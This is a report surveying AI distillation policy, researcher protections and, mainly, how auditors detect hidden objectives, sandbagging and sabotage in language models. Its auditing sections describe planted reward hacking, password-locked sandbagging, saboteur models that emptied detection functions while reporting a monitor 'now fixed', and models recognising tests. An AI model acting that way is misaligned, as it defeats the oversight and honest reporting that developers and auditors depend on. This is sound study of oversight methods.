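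The low average is good evidence, but it could hide a short copied passage. Models can store far more of their training text than they normally reproduce. Beck Reed Riden describes an experiment on 81 copyrighted books in which researchers fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. Before the fine-tuning, the models produced almost no exact text. Afterward, they reproduced up to 85–90% of some books that were not part of the fine-tuning. A developer who asks such a model for a rewrite can't be sure that every line is new, and should compare the result with the original function by function.

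A model trained on the original can't meet the strict clean-room standard, because it has effectively read the code. A developer could use a model that wasn't trained on the library, but AI companies rarely publish enough about their training data to prove this. The standard is easier to meet for closed software. If a program's source code has never been public, one agent could decompile it and write a description, and a second agent with no access to the first one's work could write the replacement from that description. AI-written clean-room copies of commercial programs may therefore be easier to defend than AI rewrites of open-source ones. This applies less to Claude Code, because copies of its leaked source have been online since March and later models may have trained on them.

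A rewrite can also give its new owner less copyright protection than expected. If Claude wrote most of chardet 7.0.0 by itself, US copyright may not cover those parts, and others could use them without following even the MIT licence. Copyright would still cover Blanchard's own contributions, such as any text he wrote himself.

### Government action on distillation

US officials spent much of 2026 looking for penalties that would work against foreign companies. On 23 April the White House science office issued a memo, NSTM-4, that accused organisations "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale but imposed no penalties. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that the memo committed the government to share information with AI companies, develop defences with them and consider ways to hold the distillers accountable.

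The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the day before the memo, would go further. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the foreign organisations responsible, whose names would go on a public list. Officials would then vote on whether to restrict American exports to them by adding them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets.

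Just Security supports sanctions but says the public record does not yet show how much any particular Chinese company depends on distillation. The reports required by the bill might show this, which would help in judging whether penalties would change anything.

In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported concerns in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the bill's definition of the offence relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. Critics want the definition to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

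As of mid-October, the United States had not added Chinese model developers to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A month later, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

Another House bill, announced in October, would have NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open-weight developers rely on.

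The Senate's proposed defence bill would restrict the use of models rather than punish copying. Zhou reports that it would bar the Department of Defense from using models from ten named Chinese companies, among others, and models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. To enforce the ban on distilled models, officials would need to determine whether one model was trained on another's outputs.

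### Protection for researchers

A researcher testing whether a chatbot is biased or leaks private data may use some of the same methods as a distiller, such as sending thousands of automated prompts. In 2023, researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 to study the trustworthiness of AI systems, including biased and sexually explicit outputs. The Office refused in October 2024.

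The head of the Copyright Office considered such research important but found that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201 (Federal Register, 2024). An exemption would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. The telecommunications agency NTIA, which advises on these decisions, disagreed with the decision to refuse an exemption. It thought that section 1201 wouldn't apply to most of the research but that some prompts might count as breaking a digital lock, and it accepted researchers' statements that the law was discouraging their work. Exemptions last three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

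Security researchers already have an exemption for good-faith work on devices they acquired lawfully, or on other systems with the permission of the owner or operator. Someone who looks for flaws in a chatbot app on their own phone is therefore in a much better legal position than someone who tests the model on the company's servers without permission. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has also had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the anti-hacking law. But the policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and a study of bias may not count as security research.

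An AI company can remove most of these risks by promising not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow agreed rules. Without that promise, anyone outside the company who studies a hosted model does so under the company's terms.

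## What auditors and regulators could see

Most outsiders who study a hosted model have only the access its developer sells to everyone. An auditor can get more if the developer agrees or the law requires it. This matters because some of what an auditor needs to know may never appear in the model's outputs.

### What an auditor needs to know

The biggest worry is usually that a model has a hidden objective or a back door. Examining the model's outputs can reveal one but can't rule one out. An auditor with the weights can also look for evidence inside the model and retrain a copy to find out what it can do. Even then, the auditor isn't guaranteed to find a back door, since a trainer can in principle plant one that nobody can detect.

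An auditor also has to check that customers are using the system the developer tested. If the deployed and tested systems give clearly different answers, something has changed. Similar answers are much weaker evidence that nothing has, because a new filter or system prompt may affect answers only occasionally. With access to the servers, the auditor could compare hashes (short fingerprints) of the two weight files. Matching hashes show that the weights are the same. The auditor would still have to read the surrounding code, partly to make sure it doesn't treat the auditor's account differently from everyone else's.

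Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about models subverting their developers: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the company would detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with an ordinary account could repeat some of the tests. To check the other claims, an auditor would need training records, logs of internal use and the model's unedited reasoning.

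### How much queries can show

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sorted auditing methods by the access they require:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests and hand-written attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
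| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy the weights | Gradient-based attacks, mechanistic interpretability, further training |
| White-box | The weights themselves | The ability to copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documentation, results of internal tests | Checks on the data and the developer's methods |

The last row is separate from the other four. An open-weight model, for example, usually comes without its training data or the developer's internal test results.

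Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Gradients show how small changes to an input would change the result, so an auditor can use them to search directly for inputs that make the model fail. An auditor who sees only outputs has to guess inputs or estimate the gradients from many queries. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were white-box attacks on open models that also worked on the closed ones.

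White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Comparing its answers can reveal examples of this but can't rule it out. If classifiers can't predict a user's politics from the model's activations, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to those politics, though a better classifier might succeed where the others failed.

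Some problems are easier to find in the training data than in the model. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used datasets that found hateful and child-abuse material earlier checks had missed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because they can get concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves only by querying it. Queries are also easy to repeat, work with any system design, and carry less risk than stronger access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more than black-box access.

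It also says that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if a model can recognise a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in Anthropic's safety tests.

The same doubt applies to newer results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An outside auditor could run a similar test through the public interface and also get 0%. The auditor would need Astra's activations, or at least its raw reasoning, to find out whether it had behaved well because it recognised the test. *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses test awareness as an issue for OpenAI's own fixed tests.

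### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can measure how well audits work by planting a problem in a model and having other people look for it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, known as reward hacking, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

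A team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the teams with AI agents, which researchers can restart as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts.

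The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That is less than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance, five attempts would be enough for an even chance that at least one was right:

1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

So the agents probably made many of the same mistakes, or the pooling step passed over some correct answers.

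Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to success. Its researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Two other agents did narrower tasks. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named, and in 88% of runs its test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. Anthropic has already used this agent in its assessment of Claude 4.

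### Which tools help an agent

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of targets by planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess. The milder form of this training used examples of good denials, and the stricter form added confessions marked as bad. Each behaviour therefore has four versions, for a total of 56 models.

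The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and another language model counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
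| Chat and user impersonation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three methods, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automatic testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best methods, the agent has the model continue a piece of raw text, write the user's next message, or finish an answer that someone else has started, rather than simply questioning it. Each method can reveal something the model learned to hide when answering as an assistant. For example, when the model that favours Anthropic researchers wrote user messages, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues class all three methods as black-box, but ordinary customers often can't use them, because many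 chat interfaces fix the format of a conversation.

The methods helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of inputs. On its own, the agent did not try text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where it was available.

Tools that look inside the model were less useful overall, but they sometimes helped a lot. One model expressed scepticism about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse dictionary and 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box methods succeeded in 15.

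The effect of the internal tools depended on how the target had been trained. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest targets had learned from example conversations and received the stricter training. On those, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which of these targets most resembles a leading model with a problem that arose by accident.

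Often the agent had the right evidence but misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only passed the given tests. The sparse dictionary pointed to features for competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another model became more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agent concluded that the model was flattering its users.

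Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's reports, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts to identify models that gave in to users' mistakes, up from 17 with chat alone. But its successes on models with a strong concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, partly because it relied on the reports and asked fewer questions of its own.

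These success rates are generous in that an agent could sometimes be right without investigating anything, by always listing ten common faults. A real auditor also wouldn't know which of the ten guesses to believe. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the main results don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. However, a stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might do considerably better.

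### Models that hide what they can do

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did measure false accusations in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, and two partner organisations.

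A red team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, doing worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

In 160 hours of combined work, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models and missed one of the sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it got two of five right, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

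The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked like a lack of ability. Probes, simple detectors that read a model's activations, did better than the black-box methods and correctly flagged one sandbagger on many tasks. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team could not tell which warnings to trust.

Training was the most effective method. Training on a single worked example from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging.

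This ambiguity may not matter for many audits. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is can train it and then measure it, without finding out whether it was sandbagging. The auditor needs permission to train the model, and also needs examples of correct answers from the same kind of test, since examples from other tests did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own may be harder to train to full performance than a password-locked one.

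### Checking the auditing AI

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs on new models before release. They prepared five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including three trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. These three made little effort to hide the sabotage. When asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI behaviour, one made the detection functions return empty lists and reported that the service was "now fixed".

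Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, along with scores and a summary for each model. Bowman, who did not know which models were which, studied these for up to two hours and classified all five models correctly. Only one of the three saboteurs stood out from Petri's overall summaries and average scores alone.

The program had found clear evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual conversations nearly always described that evidence correctly, but combining the results obscured it. Suppose a model behaves badly in 20 of 2,000 conversations, and each of those scores 10 for misconduct while the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.08, which nobody would notice. Bowman caught the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

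All five variants also behaved worse in general than the released Sonnet 4.5, and all that minor misbehaviour made the sabotage harder to spot. Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri would have caught every saboteur by itself if the innocent models had behaved as well as the released one. They have not yet tested saboteurs that try to avoid detection.

An auditing model may also share the weaknesses of the model it audits. Anthropic uses existing Claude models to help build, monitor and assess new ones, and Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned Claude could undermine that work. Even without sabotage, if two models learned from similar data that a certain flaw in code is acceptable, neither will report it.

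Using a second model from another company should help, but how much depends on how often the two miss the same problems. If each misses 30% of problems, together they miss 9% when their mistakes are unrelated and 30% when their mistakes are identical. Models from different companies train on much of the same public text, and some have trained on each other's outputs, so together they would probably miss somewhere between 9% and 30%.

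A wrong audit report can be as convincing as a right one. Elastic's researchers hid a second program inside an encryption tool, and Claude Opus 4.6 described the tool as ordinary. Readers can catch some errors by asking the auditing AI for claims they can test. If the claim is that a phrase triggers a back door, they can run the model with and without the phrase. If the claim is that a feature causes some behaviour, they can suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour stops.

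When an auditing AI reports no problems, it gives others no specific finding to test, yet companies rely on these reports when they release a model. The best available check is to test the auditor. Before or during a real audit, someone could give the auditing AI several extra models, some with planted problems and some without, and not say which are which. If it misses the planted problems, its clean reports deserve little trust. Taylor and colleagues' game shows why the test needs to include models without planted problems.

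### How much to expect from interpretability

Visible reasoning has become less informative, which makes evidence from inside the model more valuable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

Researchers disagree about how good that evidence can get. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the same year, Nanda argued that interpretability won't become reliable enough to find deception in very capable models, and that developers should treat it as one layer of defence among several.

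Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for UK AISI in *Loss of Oversight* and reached a view close to Nanda's. They call methods for looking inside a model a promising backstop that isn't yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes are starting to appear in commercial systems, while more advanced methods remain experimental. They also warn that models that recognise tests already threaten the validity of some audits.

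The auditing games mostly support Nanda too. Internal tools were important in Anthropic's game, helped with some AuditBench models and hurt with others, and produced false alarms in the sandbagging game. None was reliable enough to use alone. However, most of these games tested general-purpose tools on deliberately altered models, and the best tools of 2027 may be quite different. Amodei's goal also covers only "most problems", which is a lower bar than catching a model that is trying to deceive its auditors, so he and Nanda could both be right.

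### What the law lets regulators inspect

Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives regulators explicit powers to inspect high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities can demand full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing, remotely if necessary. They can get the source code only if they give reasons, need it to check compliance, and have found that tests based on the documentation and data are not enough.

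Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, to check whether they comply when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

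Neither article mentions weights, which is odd because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on them. The phrase "other technical means" in Article 92 is broad enough that the AI Office could reasonably ask to analyse the weights on the developer's own servers. Article 74's right to see the training data may be more useful to an inspector than its carefully restricted right to see code.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles apply from 2 August 2026. The requirements for most high-risk systems were due to start the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Until those requirements apply, inspectors have much less to enforce under Article 74.

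Companies have resisted this kind of access. Casper and colleagues quote Google as telling the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Google's doubt about the value of source code is reasonable for language models, but auditing inputs and outputs is not enough either.

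In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers of certain large models to share test results with the federal government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A much narrower rule in New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

### Inspecting a model without leaking it

Developers worry that an auditor with white-box access could leak the weights or training methods. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. In one, auditors send their analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results, so the weights never leave the servers. The developer would still have to restrict some results, because an auditor could reconstruct the model from certain combinations of weights and activations.

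Auditors could also write their tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer would then run the tests on the real model and data. This protects the developer's secrets well, but auditors have to trust the developer to use the right model and report the results honestly.

A third option is to have auditors work at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors handle confidential information under non-disclosure agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire those employees.

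OpenAI is now trying on-site audits. Its first assessors are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026. Transluce, a non-profit research group, sets out the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It was to send staff for six weeks from early December.

They get access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine selected internal tests, many transcripts from training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. The announcement doesn't mention access to weights or activations, and Transluce says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

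OpenAI keeps considerable control. It must approve the staff and any requests for more access. It sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so the public may learn least about the models that outsiders can't test themselves.

The terms include some protection against a whitewash. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and, apart from those restrictions, has editorial control of the report. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and whether refusals or redactions affected its conclusions. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not yet agreed how much Transluce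 will be able to see.
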